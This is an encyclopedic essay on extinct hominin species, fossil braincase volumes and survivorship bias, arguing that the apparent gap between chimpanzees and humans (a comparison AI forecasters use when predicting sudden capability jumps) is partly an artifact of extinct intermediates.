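# Extinct human relatives and the apparent gap between apes and humans

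## Chimpanzees, modern humans and the extinct species between them

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of modern humans, *Homo sapiens*. The chimpanzee and human lines separated roughly 6 to 7 million years ago. Chimpanzees now live in the forests and woodlands of equatorial Africa and make simple tools from twigs and leaves, while humans live on every continent, farm, write and build machines. The term "ape–human gap" refers to the difference between living chimpanzees and living humans in mental ability and in what they produce with it.

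Many other species, all now extinct, once lived on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Two of the best known are *Homo erectus*, an upright toolmaker that lasted for nearly two million years, and the Neanderthals, the large-brained people of Ice Age Europe and western Asia. Charles Darwin suspected that extinction is a large part of why the gap between humans and apes looks so wide, and the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf has since argued this at length. If *H. erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, psychologists could give them the same puzzles as chimpanzees and modern humans. The scores might show one wide gap, several small ones, or no clear gap.

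Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) care about the gap between chimpanzees and humans because a short evolutionary distance seems to have produced a vast difference in power. A human brain has only about three times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet humans decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. The reasoning is that if a modest change in primate brains had this effect, a modest improvement in an AI system might also suddenly make it far more capable. But the comparison uses only chimpanzees and modern humans, and the species between them are extinct. It is therefore open to survivorship bias, the error that comes from studying only the cases that survived a selection process.

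### The family tree

A hominin is any species, living or extinct, on the human side of the split from the chimpanzee line. The last common ancestor is the population from which both lines descend. It was not a chimpanzee, and the chimpanzee line has had as long to change since the split as the human line has. Geneticists estimate that chimpanzees and bonobos diverged only one to two million years ago, so the chimpanzee as a distinct species may be no older than *H. erectus*. Very few fossils from the chimpanzee side exist, so it is tempting to use living chimpanzees as a substitute for the ancestor.

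Fossil skulls suggest that the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans had a somewhat smaller brain than chimpanzees have today. Brain tissue does not fossilise, so researchers measure endocranial volume, the volume of the braincase. The oldest skull that may be hominin, that of *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* from Chad, is about 7 million years old. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives its volume as 360–370 ml, and gives 300–350 ml for *Ardipithecus ramidus*, an East African species of about 4.4 million years ago. Living chimpanzees average 405 ml. The evidence is thin because there is only one skull for each extinct species.

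Early researchers pictured human evolution as a ladder. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, recounts that the German biologist Ernst Haeckel invented a speechless "ape-man" to fill the rung between apes and people, and that the Dutch anatomist Eugène Dubois went to the East Indies in 1887 to find it. At Trinil, on Java, Dubois dug up a low, thick-browed skullcap in 1891 and a very human-looking thighbone the next year. He calculated that the creature's brain, allowing for body size, was twice as developed as an ape's and half as developed as a human's, which put it almost exactly where Haeckel's ape-man belonged. Biologists now classify the skullcap as *H. erectus* and have given up the idea of a single missing link.

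The view of human evolution as a ladder lasted much longer. In 1950 the ornithologist Ernst Mayr argued that the human way of life was too broad to leave room for more than one hominin species at a time, so every fossil had to belong to a single lineage. Tattersall and colleagues blame this view for decades of squeezing dissimilar fossils into too few species. They favour recognising many species, while other specialists recognise fewer. But there is no longer serious doubt that several hominin species coexisted, and the family tree appears to have many branches.

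Nield (2026), in *New Fossil Confirms a Human Ancestor Appeared 200,000 Years Earlier Than Expected*, describes 18 fossils from Drimolen, a quarry near Johannesburg. *H. erectus* lived there about 2 million years ago beside *Paranthropus robustus*, a heavy-jawed hominin with big teeth for tough food. The excavators assigned one of the 18 fossils to *H. erectus* and 14 to *P. robustus*. Jesse Martin, one of the excavators, puts the overall ratio at Drimolen at more than ten to one in favour of *P. robustus*. Bones in a cave are only a rough guide to how many of each species lived in the area, and many of these are small fragments. Still, an observer at the time would have had little reason to expect *H. erectus* to outlast *P. robustus*.

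An intermediate lineage is an extinct hominin species or population that lay between apes and modern humans in some stated trait. *P. robustus* was intermediate in brain size, with an average endocranial volume of 493 ml, a little above a chimpanzee's. An intermediate lineage need not be anyone's ancestor, and *P. robustus* left no living descendants. Most intermediate lineages were side branches off the human stem lineage, the stretch of the human branch before the earliest split among people now living. Every side branch of that stretch is extinct.

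Some of the lineages also interbred after they had separated. Many people today inherit a few per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure among Neandertals* (2026) reports that two Neanderthal genomes contain segments from the Denisovans, an Asian population that researchers first recognised from ancient DNA.

In PBS's *Hobbits, Neanderthals, and Dragon Man with Ella Al-Shamahi*, the palaeoanthropologist Ella Al-Shamahi counts about seven other human species that overlapped with *H. sapiens*, and she expects the number to change. Some of the seven probably died out long before others, so the count fits the whole history of our species better than any single date.

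### The main groups

The table gives typical endocranial volumes, mostly species averages from Tattersall and colleagues.

| Group | Approximate dates (years ago) | Typical endocranial volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee, for comparison | living | 405 ml |
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 4.2 million to 1.5 million | 370–510 ml |
| Early *Homo* (*H. habilis*, *H. rudolfensis*) | over 2 million to 1.5 million | 610–790 ml |
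| *H. erectus* | 2 million to 110,000 | 825 ml (Africa), 960 ml (Asia) |
| *H. heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 | 1,230 ml |
| Neanderthals | 450,000 (early forms) to 40,000 | 1,415 ml |
| *H. naledi* | about 300,000 | 465–610 ml |
| Denisovans | over 200,000 to under 80,000 | 1,420 ml (one skull) |
| *H. floresiensis* | 190,000 to 50,000 | 426 ml (one skull) |
| *H. sapiens* | over 300,000 to today | 1,500 ml (Ice Age), 1,330 ml (today) |

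Some rows in the table are better supported than others. The Neanderthal average comes from 25 skulls and the figure for living people from more than 500. The end date for *H. erectus* comes from fossils found at Ngandong on Java. *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader's Cave)* (Curnoe, Sauffi and colleagues, 2025) places these fossils at 117,000 to 108,000 years ago. It also lists *H. luzonensis*, a species that lived in the Philippines about 67,000 years ago, which is missing from the table because nobody has found its braincase.

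*H. naledi* of South Africa and *H. floresiensis* of the Indonesian island of Flores are hard to fit into a steady progression from apes to humans. Both had brains close to the size of an ape's, yet both lived within the last few hundred thousand years. *Taphonomic analysis at Liang Bua reveals the behavioral and technological capabilities of Homo floresiensis* (2026) reports that the dates for *H. floresiensis* come from cave layers with no trace of *H. sapiens*. Tattersall and colleagues would remove both species from the genus *Homo*.

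*H. heidelbergensis* is the least certain species in the table, which uses the name only as a label for large-brained skulls of a certain age. Textbooks long presented it as the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans. Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues (2026), in *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage*, doubt that the fossils under that name form a coherent species. They think most of the Eurasian ones belong with the Neanderthals and Denisovans or with the shared ancestors of those two groups. They cite a genetic estimate that the common ancestor of modern humans, Neanderthals and Denisovans lived 765,000 to 550,000 years ago. They also describe jaws, teeth and vertebrae from a cave in Casablanca, about 773,000 years old, that may come from a population close to that ancestor.

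### Two Chinese skulls

Until 2025, researchers knew little about what Denisovans' faces looked like, because they had only scraps of bone, some teeth and a great deal of DNA. A nearly complete skull from Harbin in north-eastern China, 146,000 years old and nicknamed Dragon Man, had been given its own species name, *Homo longi*. Fu (2025) and her team recovered 95 usable proteins from the skull and found variants that best matched Denisovans. Scientific American's *First Near-Complete Denisovan Skull Reveals What This Ancient Human Cousin Looked Like* adds that Fu then extracted mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited from the mother, from a chip of hardened dental plaque. Its closest match was with early Denisovans from Siberia. The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks told The New York Times (2025) that the mystery was solved.

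A third line of evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Candidate Denisovan fossils identified through gene regulatory phenotyping*, Mishol, Herzlinger and colleagues (2025) predicted skull features from Denisovan gene regulation and then searched the fossil record for skulls that matched. Harbin was among the three best matches, along with Dali, from China, and Kabwe 1, from Zambia, both of which Tattersall and colleagues had assigned to *H. heidelbergensis*.

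The place of Yunxian 2, a crushed skull from central China, is much less settled. Science News' *An ancient Chinese skull might change how we see our human roots* describes how Xiaobo Feng and colleagues rebuilt it digitally in 2025 and compared it with 104 other skulls and jaws. They took it to be about 1 million years old and placed it early on the line that led to *H. longi* and the Denisovans. In their tree, Denisovans are closer to modern humans than to Neanderthals, and the *H. longi* and *H. sapiens* lines split 1.32 million years ago. Both results conflict with the DNA evidence, which indicates that Neanderthals and Denisovans are sister groups and that the ancestor they share with us lived much later. The genomes deserve more weight on the order of branching. Skull traits in this period are hard to sort into lineages, as the anthropologist Sheela Athreya pointed out when the reconstruction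 appeared.

In February 2026 a different team redated the Yunxian skulls to about 1.77 million years ago and assigned them to *H. erectus*. They measured aluminium-26 and beryllium-10, two radioactive isotopes that cosmic rays create in quartz near the surface. Burial nearly stops their production, and because aluminium-26 decays faster than beryllium-10, the ratio between them gives the time since burial. Chris Stringer, who co-authored the 2025 reconstruction, told Live Science (*Homo erectus skulls found in China are almost 1.8 million years old*) that such an age would be "completely out of sync with the rest of the fossil record". Stringer has a model to defend, but his objection is fair, because the new date and the Denisovan placement can't both be right. Together they would make the Denisovan line more than twice as old as the genetic estimate allows.

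Researchers may yet find more branches. Cassella (2026), in *Ancient Fossils Reveal a Mysterious Human Lineage in Southern China*, reports that some researchers think four isolated teeth, the youngest at least 43,000 years old, belong to another, unnamed lineage. Classifications based on teeth call for caution. Hawks (2026), in *Another rethink of Homo erectus and Denisovans with ancient proteins*, examined a similar set from the same part of China, which its discoverers had assigned to *H. erectus*. He objected that the key comparisons included only one possible Denisovan tooth, and that recent protein studies of such fossils have depended on one or two amino acid positions.

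### Distance, steps and speed

Arguments about the ape–human gap tend to conflate the distance between chimpanzees and modern humans, the steps between them, and the speed at which hominins covered that distance. Extinct species provide different evidence about each.

Distance here means the difference between living chimpanzees and living humans on a stated measure. In endocranial volume it is 925 ml (1,330 ml for humans minus 405 ml for chimpanzees). In technology or political power it is far larger, though nobody has an agreed scale for it. If *H. erectus* and the Neanderthals had survived, humans would have a living species closer to them than chimpanzees are, but the distance between humans and chimpanzees would be no smaller on any measure.

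Extinct species certainly provide intermediate steps in brain volume between chimpanzees and modern humans. The averages for the two living species differ by 925 ml, but when Tattersall and colleagues' averages for extinct species are included, the widest gap between neighbours is 268 ml, from Asian *H. erectus* at 959 ml to *H. heidelbergensis* at 1,227 ml. Individual skulls overlap even there, since the largest *H. erectus* braincase in the sample held 1,225 ml and the smallest *H. heidelbergensis* 1,165 ml. Whether mental abilities were graded in the same way is much harder to establish, because a small change in how a brain is organised could greatly change what it can do. Tattersall and colleagues believe that something like this happened when *H. sapiens* began to think in symbols.

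An increase in braincase volume of 925 ml over 6.5 million years averages about 140 ml per million years, but that average is misleading because almost all the growth came after about 4.2 million years ago. *Australopithecus anamensis*, which lived around that time, had a braincase of some 370 ml, hardly different from that of *Sahelanthropus* nearly three million years earlier. From 3 million years ago to the *H. sapiens* of the last Ice Age, the rate was closer to 350 ml per million years.

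Finding another intermediate species adds a step to the series but does not show that the change was slow, because many steps can occur quickly. A new date can change the estimate of speed without adding any species. For example, the Yunxian skulls, previously dated to about 1 million years ago, held larger brains than the skulls from Dmanisi in Georgia, where the oldest hominin fossils outside Africa were found and brain size averaged 640 ml. If the Yunxian skulls are 1.77 million years old, about the same age as the Dmanisi fossils, some hominins had brains well above the Dmanisi size much earlier than the previous date implied.

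## How extinction turns a graded series into a gap

Charles Darwin worked out most of this argument before anyone had found a fossil he would accept as a link between apes and humans. In *On the Origin of Species*, he wrote that birds look so distinct from all other vertebrates because the forms that once connected them with the other classes have died out. He thought that fewer of the links between fishes and amphibians had died out, and fewer still within the crustaceans, where a long and partly broken chain of living species joins very different animals.

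Darwin wrote in 1872 that extinction had only "defined the groups" and had "by no means made them". If every form that had ever lived suddenly reappeared, he argued, nobody could define one group so as to separate it from the next, because intermediates would cross every boundary. But the forms would still have their places on the family tree, just as one can point to a branch of a real tree even though it merges with its neighbour at the fork.

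Darwin Online's comparison of all six editions shows that Darwin trimmed this passage. Through the 1866 edition, it claimed that all the groups would blend by steps as fine as those between existing varieties. He cut that claim in 1869, though he still supposed equally fine links in the example that follows. The cut hardly matters for classification, but it matters for the ape–human gap because people disagree about the size of the steps, and the thought experiment assumes they are small.

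Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, applied the argument to humans. Some naturalists had placed humans in a separate kingdom because of their mental powers. Darwin replied by comparing two kinds of insect. A young female scale insect attaches herself to a plant, sucks its sap and never moves again, while ants build, store food, keep aphids and go to war. He judged the mental difference between them greater than that between a human and the highest of the other mammals, yet no one had put the two insects in separate classes. He admitted that other insects bridge the gap between ants and scale insects, while no living animal bridges the one between humans and apes. But he wrote that such breaks, which also separate the elephant and the platypus from other mammals, "depend merely on the number of related forms which have become extinct".

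"Merely" is too strong, because two lines have to diverge before extinction can leave a gap between them. Darwin allowed in the same chapter that one of three related lines might change enormously while the other two hardly changed. The tuatara, a New Zealand reptile, is a counterexample. Its line separated from that of lizards and snakes some 250 million years ago and all its close relatives are extinct, but it still looks much like a lizard.

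The same passage in *The Descent of Man* ranks living peoples. Darwin predicted that "civilised" races would exterminate "savage" ones and that the apes would disappear too, and he placed Black Africans and Aboriginal Australians closer to the gorilla than Europeans are. That ranking is false. All living people belong to one species, the same 6 to 7 million years separate every population from the common ancestor with chimpanzees, and no population is a halfway stage between apes and other humans. Darwin's argument doesn't need the ranking, because the intermediates are extinct species such as *H. erectus*. He was right that the extinction of the great apes would widen the gap without any change in humans, since our closest living relatives would then be more distant ones.

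### Dawkins, Gould and Suddendorf

*Gaps in the Mind*, by the biologist Richard Dawkins (1993), uses gulls as an example in which the intermediates are still alive. In Britain the herring gull and the lesser black-backed gull are distinct species that differ in colour and do not interbreed. Dawkins wrote that herring gulls gradually turn into lesser black-backed gulls as one travels west around the North Pole, and that each population can breed with the next. Biologists call this a ring species. Dawkins argued that any two related species are potentially the ends of such a ring, but that in most cases the linking populations are dead. Later genetic studies did not support such a simple ring of gulls, so the example is better used as an illustration than as evidence.

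Dawkins imagined humans and apes connected by a chain of mothers and daughters holding hands. A woman on the coast of Somalia holds her mother's hand, her mother holds the grandmother's, and so on inland. At one yard per person and about half a million generations, the chain reaches the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees in under 300 miles. The ancestor also holds the hand of a second daughter, whose descendants form a line back to the coast that ends in a living chimpanzee. Anyone who walked the whole chain would find no daughter who differed from her mother more than daughters usually do.

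The chain represents descent correctly, but it can't show that change was slow. If a braincase grew by 960 ml over half a million generations, the average increase would be about 0.002 ml per generation. If all that growth happened in a tenth of the generations, the average would still be only about 0.02 ml. Growth that looked abrupt in the fossil record would therefore be too small to notice between parents and their children.

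Dawkins cared mainly about ethics. He thought it was "sheer luck" that the intermediates had died out, and that finding a single surviving *Australopithecus* would wreck moral codes that depend on a sharp line between humans and animals.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould (2000), in *Only Human*, credited Darwin with the idea that if every form between living humans, living chimpanzees and their common ancestor were still alive, they would form a complete continuum and no true distinction would be possible. Gould was famous for arguing that species stay much the same for most of their existence and change in comparatively short bursts, so he evidently saw no conflict between unbroken descent and a very uneven pace of change.

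Thomas Suddendorf, whose book *The Gap* came out in 2013, has done the most to bring the idea into psychology. He compared apes with humans, including young children, in language, foresight, understanding of other minds, intelligence, culture and morality. He concluded that two traits account for most of the difference: an open-ended ability to imagine situations and a strong drive to link minds with others. He thinks the difference is real, and the University of Queensland's *About the Book* page calls it an "undeniable chasm". But he also thinks extinction explains why humans look so isolated. In the University of Queensland's *Understanding humans' place in nature* (2013), he points out that only two thousand generations ago our ancestors still shared the planet with several smart, upright-walking relatives. He says our ancestors "may well have had a hand in their extinctions", whereas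 Dawkins attributes the gap to luck. He also expects the gap to keep growing as people kill off the apes.

Suddendorf goes further than Darwin in one respect. According to Scientific American's *MIND Reviews*, he holds that many extinct hominins had both of the traits he considers key and were therefore more like modern humans than like great apes. If Neanderthals and others were that close to modern humans, bringing them back would give humans the company of similar species but might leave a wide gap between all of them and chimpanzees.

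### What extinction does to the spacing

Six hypothetical species have braincases of 390, 450, 600, 900, 1,200 and 1,350 ml, rounded figures spaced a little like those of real apes and hominins. The table shows the differences in volume between neighbouring species, depending on which of the middle four survive.

| Surviving intermediates | Steps between neighbours | Largest step |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 60, 150, 300, 300 and 150 ml | 300 ml |
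| 900 ml only | 510 and 450 ml | 510 ml |
| 450 ml only | 60 and 900 ml | 900 ml |
| None | 960 ml | 960 ml |

Losing all four intermediates more than triples the largest step, from 300 to 960 ml, although no species' brain size has changed and the two end species are 960 ml apart in every row. A naturalist who saw only the last row might think that brain size had increased by 960 ml in a single step, when no step in the full series was more than 300 ml.

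How much a surviving species would narrow the gap depends on the species and on the trait being compared. A survivor with a 900 ml braincase, about the size of *H. erectus*'s, would nearly halve the gap in brain volume. One with 450 ml, closer to Dawkins's surviving *Australopithecus*, would reduce it only from 960 to 900 ml. But because *Australopithecus* walked upright, its survival would close much of the gap in how apes and humans move.

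The example is weak as an argument because it starts by assuming a graded series. The last row of the table would look the same if the middle four had never existed.

### How much the lack of living intermediates proves

The absence of living intermediates still counts for something, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose that the path from ape-like to human-like was gradual, and that along the way it left a number of side lineages that stayed at intermediate levels. The alternative is a true jump, in which no lineage ever settled in between. After a true jump it is certain that no intermediate is alive today. After a gradual path, if there were $n$ intermediate lineages and each had an independent chance $p$ of surviving, the chance that none did is $(1-p)^n$. The absence therefore favours a jump by

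$$\frac{1}{(1-p)^n} \text{ to } 1.$$

With eight lineages and a 5% chance of survival for each, the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66%. The absence then favours a jump by only 1.5 to 1, so someone who began with even odds should end up about 60% confident in a jump. If each lineage had a 50% chance of survival, however, all eight would die out only once in 256 times. The absence would then favour a jump by 256 to 1, and the same person should end up more than 99% confident.

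The size of the gap therefore depends largely on a lineage's chance of survival. Budd and Mann (2018), in *History is written by the victors*, estimate this chance with a birth–death model, in which every species has a fixed chance per million years of splitting in two and a fixed chance of dying out. When the two rates are equal, the chance that a lineage still has living descendants after $t$ million years is $1/(1+\mu t)$, where $\mu$ is the extinction rate. They treat 0.5 extinctions per species per million years as a probably conservative rate for birds, based on other land vertebrates, and cite estimates of up to 2 for mammals.

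| Age of each of the eight lineages | Extinction rate (per species per million years) | Chance that each survives | Odds in favour of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million years | 0.5 | 50% | 256 to 1 |
| 2 million years | 2 | 20% | 6 to 1 |
| 6 million years | 0.5 | 25% | 10 to 1 |
| 6 million years | 2 | 8% | 2 to 1 |

These figures support Darwin's argument less than the 5% case does. A Victorian who knew only living species and assumed a modest extinction rate would have had a reasonable basis for suspecting a jump. For brain volume, that suspicion would have been wrong, because intermediate skulls exist. In one way, the model overstates the chances of an intermediate form surviving, because a lineage can survive and still change so much that it is no longer intermediate.

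The number of side lineages is also uncertain. Twenty of them, each with a 5% chance of survival, would raise the odds in favor of a jump from 1.5:1 to nearly 3:1. But a gradual path might have produced no side lineages. If a single species changed steadily from one end of the series to the other, which is called within-lineage change, the intermediates were its earlier generations, and they died without any species going extinct. If all the change happened this way, the lack of living intermediates would be no evidence for a jump.

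The assumption that the lineages died out independently most needs correcting. If there was a 50% chance of an event that would kill all eight together, and each had a 50% chance of surviving without it, the chance that none survives is just over 50%. The evidence for a jump then falls from 256 to 1 to about 2 to 1. Part of this fall occurs because each lineage now has only a 25% chance of surviving overall. Eight independent lineages with that chance would give 10 to 1. The remaining drop, from 10 to 2, occurs because the lineages tend to live or die together. Even a one-in-ten chance of such an event would reduce 256 to 1 to just under 10 to 1.

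Hominin extinctions quite plausibly shared a cause. One candidate is competition from *H. sapiens*, which would probably have most affected the species most like *H. sapiens* and left forest apes alone for much longer. If the intermediate species died out for this reason, the survivors would be apes and humans, just as they would be if evolution had jumped from one to the other.

### Why fossils are better evidence

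The philosopher Michael Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, explains why finding a fossil and failing to find one differ so much as evidence. An intermediate form that never existed can't have left a fossil, so one well-identified fossil is close to conclusive evidence that the form existed. People can agree on this even if they disagree about how easily the animal's bones would have been preserved. How much a failed search counts against the form depends on how likely diggers were to find a fossil if the form did exist. Estimating that likelihood requires guesses about where the animal lived, how it died and what happened to the rock. Strevens accepts that a failed search is some evidence against the form, but objects that nobody can say how much.

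A living *H. erectus* would be just as conclusive as a fossil one, but intermediate lineages are more likely to turn up as fossils. To be found alive, a lineage has to last until today, whereas it can leave bones at any point in its existence. Suppose, for illustration, that each of eight intermediate lineages has a 30% chance of having left a fossil that somebody has found and recognised, and a 5% chance of surviving to the present. The chance of at least one such fossil is then 94%, compared with 34% for at least one living survivor. A shared cause of extinction also reduces the chance of finding a fossil much less than the chance of finding a survivor, because an event that kills every intermediate species does nothing to bones already in the ground.

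Marshall (2019), in *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales*, gives several reasons why the beginning of a group is the hardest part to find in the fossil record. At first the group is a single lineage, probably confined to a small area, and few features distinguish its bones from those of its relatives. Its oldest known fossil is therefore younger than the group itself, often by an unknown amount. This can make a new kind of animal seem to have appeared more suddenly than it did.

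Researchers who study the deep past often draw conclusions from missing evidence even where they had little hope of finding any. Matthew Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, defends this on the practical ground that treating an absence as real gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. In the hominin case, they might investigate whether rocks of the right age and place preserve bone at all. This is a sensible way to run a research programme, but it does not solve Strevens's problem of how much weight to give the absence.

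More fossils will not make the gaps disappear either. Fischer and Steel (2008) remark in *Expected Anomalies in the Fossil Record* that every new link creates two new gaps, one on each side. They also show that a fossil of intermediate age need not be intermediate in form. In their model, the expected difference between two fossils is proportional to the total time along the branches that connect them. If three fossils come from a single unbranched line, the one with the middle date is always expected to be intermediate in form. On a branching tree, it may belong to a side branch that evolved separately. In one example, with samples from times 100, 110 and 130, the earliest and latest samples differ most on average. When the middle sample is moved to time 129, the earliest and latest become the most alike of the three pairs. The effect is small and needs a particular shape of tree, but *H.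 naledi*, with its small brain and late date, shows that a fossil's date is not a reliable guide to its position on the scale.

### Stem lineages

Palaeontologists have standard terms for describing the extinct lineages between living groups. *Diversification dynamics of total-, stem-, and crown-groups are compatible with molecular clock estimates* (Beavan, Pisani and Donoghue, 2021) defines a crown group as the living members of a group, their common ancestor and all of that ancestor's extinct descendants. The stem group consists of the extinct side branches of the stem lineage, which are more closely related to that crown group than to any other living group.

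Birds are the most familiar example. Their closest living relatives are crocodiles, and the gap between the two looks too wide to bridge. A crocodile is scaly and sprawls, while a pigeon is warm-blooded, feathered and able to fly. Dinosaurs once filled much of that gap. Many walked on two legs, some had feathers, and all those outside the crown group belong to the stem group of birds. *New mathematical model reveals how major groups arise in evolution* (2020), a release from Uppsala University, describes how the meteorite impact 66 million years ago killed nearly all the dinosaurs, leaving a tiny group that gave rise to more than 10,000 living species of bird.

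Birds and crocodiles separated about 250 million years ago. Budd and Mann cite an estimate of 120 million years for the crown group of birds, though other researchers favour a younger date. On those figures, no side branch survives from at least the first half of the bird lineage's history.

The human branch is even barer. If the deepest splits among living people are near 300,000 years old, then the stem covers about 6.2 million of the 6.5 million years since the split from chimpanzees, or roughly 95% of the branch. Even if the deepest split were one million years old, the stem would still make up about 85%. Neanderthal DNA survives in living people, but it cannot replace psychological tests of a living Neanderthal.

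The chimpanzee branch also has a long stretch with no living offshoots, lasting about 5 million years until chimpanzees and bonobos separated. The route from a living chimpanzee back to the common ancestor and forward to a living human covers 13 million years. No living species branches off during about 11 million of those years, or 86%.

These percentages measure time, which is a poor guide to how much anything changed, but they show how little of human evolution can be traced from living species. Comparing living chimpanzees with living humans would give the same result no matter when a change occurred along the human stem or how quickly.

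### The push of the past

Survival can also distort the apparent speed of evolution. Budd and Mann call one such distortion the "push of the past". Groups that have lasted to the present tend to have started with a burst of new species, even if the underlying rates of splitting and extinction never changed.

An early split makes a group more likely to survive, because a group with only one species ends if that species dies. Let $s$ be the chance that a single lineage survives to the present. With two lineages, the chance that at least one survives is $1-(1-s)^2$, which equals $s(2-s)$. An early split therefore multiplies the group's chance of survival by $2-s$, and early splits are more common among the survivors by the same factor. When $s$ is close to zero, the factor is close to 2.

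In their main example, every species has a 0.5 chance per million years of dying out and a 0.5107 chance of splitting, which over 500 million years produces a surviving group of 10,000 species. Only 2.1% of groups with these rates last that long, and the median group dies out after 2 million years. The surviving groups at first add about 1 species per existing species per million years, roughly a hundred times the underlying net rate of 0.0107. The rates in the model are constant throughout, but someone who studied only the survivors would look for something that made new species form faster early on.

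The bias continues after the opening burst. For most of its history, a stem lineage that leads to living species splits at about twice the normal rate, while the side branches that die out split at the normal rate. The effect is a little weaker for the human line because it is young. Over 6 million years, with the extinction rate of 0.5 used above, a lineage has about a 25% chance of survival, so a surviving line initially splits at 1.75 times the normal rate. On this reasoning, a surviving line should have produced a fair number of extinct relatives, so the many branches of the hominin tree are not by themselves evidence that anything unusual happened.

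The main limit of this result for the ape–human gap is that it concerns the number of species, so it would extend to brains or tools only if those changed mainly when new species formed. Budd and Mann consider a link between physical change and the formation of new species reasonable, but they concede that it has been hard to demonstrate and that some studies found none.

The bias also holds only on average. In the main example, the early rate of splitting in a single surviving group could be anywhere from zero to six times the normal rate. So we cannot infer from the survival of the human line alone that its brain grew unusually fast, or that a large brain saved it. The bias does not make any measured growth in hominin braincases less real. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the one surviving line as typical of ape lineages without looking at the many that died out.

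In a later paper, *The dynamics of stem and crown groups*, Budd and Mann (2020) found that a stem group typically flourishes until the crown group appears and then collapses, unless a mass extinction disturbs the pattern. Their model deals with whole species, so it doesn't apply directly to living humans, who are all one species. The timing in hominins looks similar, though, since the last Neanderthals died within about 260,000 years of the deepest splits among living people.

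Beavan and colleagues objected more broadly that this work relied on average outcomes and ignored how widely results can vary by chance. They ran the same kind of model many times for a group that began 500 million years ago. In 95% of the runs that produced 10,000 species, the crown group appeared between 498 and 357 million years ago. When they fixed that date at 410 million years ago, the stem group took anywhere from 8 to 319 million years to die out. Because constant rates can produce a short stem or a very long one, we can't tell from the length of the human stem whether its side branches died out by chance or from a shared cause.

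### Gaps with other causes

Darwin's explanation should be tested case by case, and the results for plants are mixed. Clark, Hetherington and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of phenotypic disparity in the plant kingdom*, scored 248 living plants on 548 traits, from the structure of sperm cells to the overall shape of the plant. The main groups formed separate clusters with large empty regions between them. When the researchers added 160 fossil plants, some fell into the empty regions, as Darwin would have expected. But algae remained far from land plants, and flowering plants remained far from conifers and their relatives. Clark and colleagues attribute the clusters partly to the extinction of intermediates and partly to the groups' evolution away from their shared ancestors and from one another. Some of the remaining space may be due to missing fossils, because certain branches, including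 the one that leads to flowering plants, have very few.

Extinction is a poor explanation for one gap among songbirds. In *Birds That Don't Exist*, Chia, Swain and colleagues (2026) studied the Passeroidea, a group of about 1,400 species that includes sparrows, finches and tanagers. They took ten body measurements from 1,378 living species, such as beak length, wing length and mass, and reduced them to four dimensions that captured 95% of the variation. They then searched for holes, combinations of measurements that no species has even though many species surround them. One hole stood out, corresponding to a medium-sized songbird with a rather thin beak. By their reconstruction, it had stayed empty for 7 million years, though a more recent dating of the family tree would cut that to 3 or 4 million.

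Chia and colleagues considered seven explanations for the hole, including extinction. If birds of this shape had once existed and died out, some trace of them should appear among the reconstructed ancestors or the known extinct species. None of the reconstructed ancestors fell in the hole. Of 60 recently extinct species, three lay near it and none inside. Chance also explained the hole poorly, since ten simulations of undirected evolution produced no gap that was both as long-lived and as closely surrounded by other species. The shape itself is possible for a songbird, because songbirds outside the group have it.

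The researchers prefer an explanation based on those outsiders, which are mostly insect-eaters that defend territories in tropical and subtropical forest. Their ancestors arrived in South America 20 to 30 million years ago, while the passeroids that most resemble them came mostly within the last 10 million. By then the outsiders apparently already occupied the niche, and the newcomers never evolved into it.

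The test of extinction was limited. All 60 extinct species died out within the last 130,000 years or so, and the reconstructed ancestors can only be ancestors of living birds, so both checks would have missed an older side branch that filled the gap and then vanished. Chia and colleagues acknowledge that older fossils could change their conclusion. Even so, the checks had a fair chance of finding some sign of extinction's effect and found none, and a different explanation fits what is known about the birds. A gap between living species may therefore exist because no species ever filled it.

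The most important difference between the ape–human gap and the songbird hole is that the brain volumes of extinct hominins fall inside the gap, while the extinct birds fell outside the hole.

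## What fossil skulls show about the growth of the human brain

Extinct hominins fill the gap in brain size between chimpanzees and living people. The ranges of braincase size that Tattersall and colleagues list for these species overlap from one to the next. *Australopithecus africanus* ranges from 400 ml, just below the chimpanzee average, to 560 ml. *H. habilis* begins at 509 ml, the Dmanisi skulls range from 546 to 775 ml, and African *H. erectus* ranges from 750 to 900 ml. Asian *H. erectus* begins at 780 ml and overlaps with *H. heidelbergensis*. The largest *H. heidelbergensis* braincase, at 1,325 ml, is bigger than the smallest from Ice Age *H. sapiens*, at 1,285 ml.

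Larger animals tend to have larger brains, but body size does not explain this series. In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019) used data on more than 200 living primates to predict each hominin species' brain size from its weight and its place in the family tree. *Australopithecus afarensis* exceeded the prediction by 59%, *H. habilis* by 98%, *H. erectus* by 121%, Neanderthals by 201% and *H. sapiens* by 238%. An earlier calculation put the human excess at 10%. Miller and colleagues object that it did not account for how closely the species are related and that it included humans when fitting the trend line, which pulls the line towards them.

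The chain of volumes contains no dates, so brains could have grown along it steadily or in bursts.

### When brains grew

*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich 2022) combined 14 earlier studies into a series of 233 skulls from the past 3.2 million years. Gingerich grouped the skulls into 100,000-year slices, roughly the precision of their dates, and found four phases. Average brain size hardly changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, hardly changed again until 700,000 years ago, and then rose until about 10,000 years ago.

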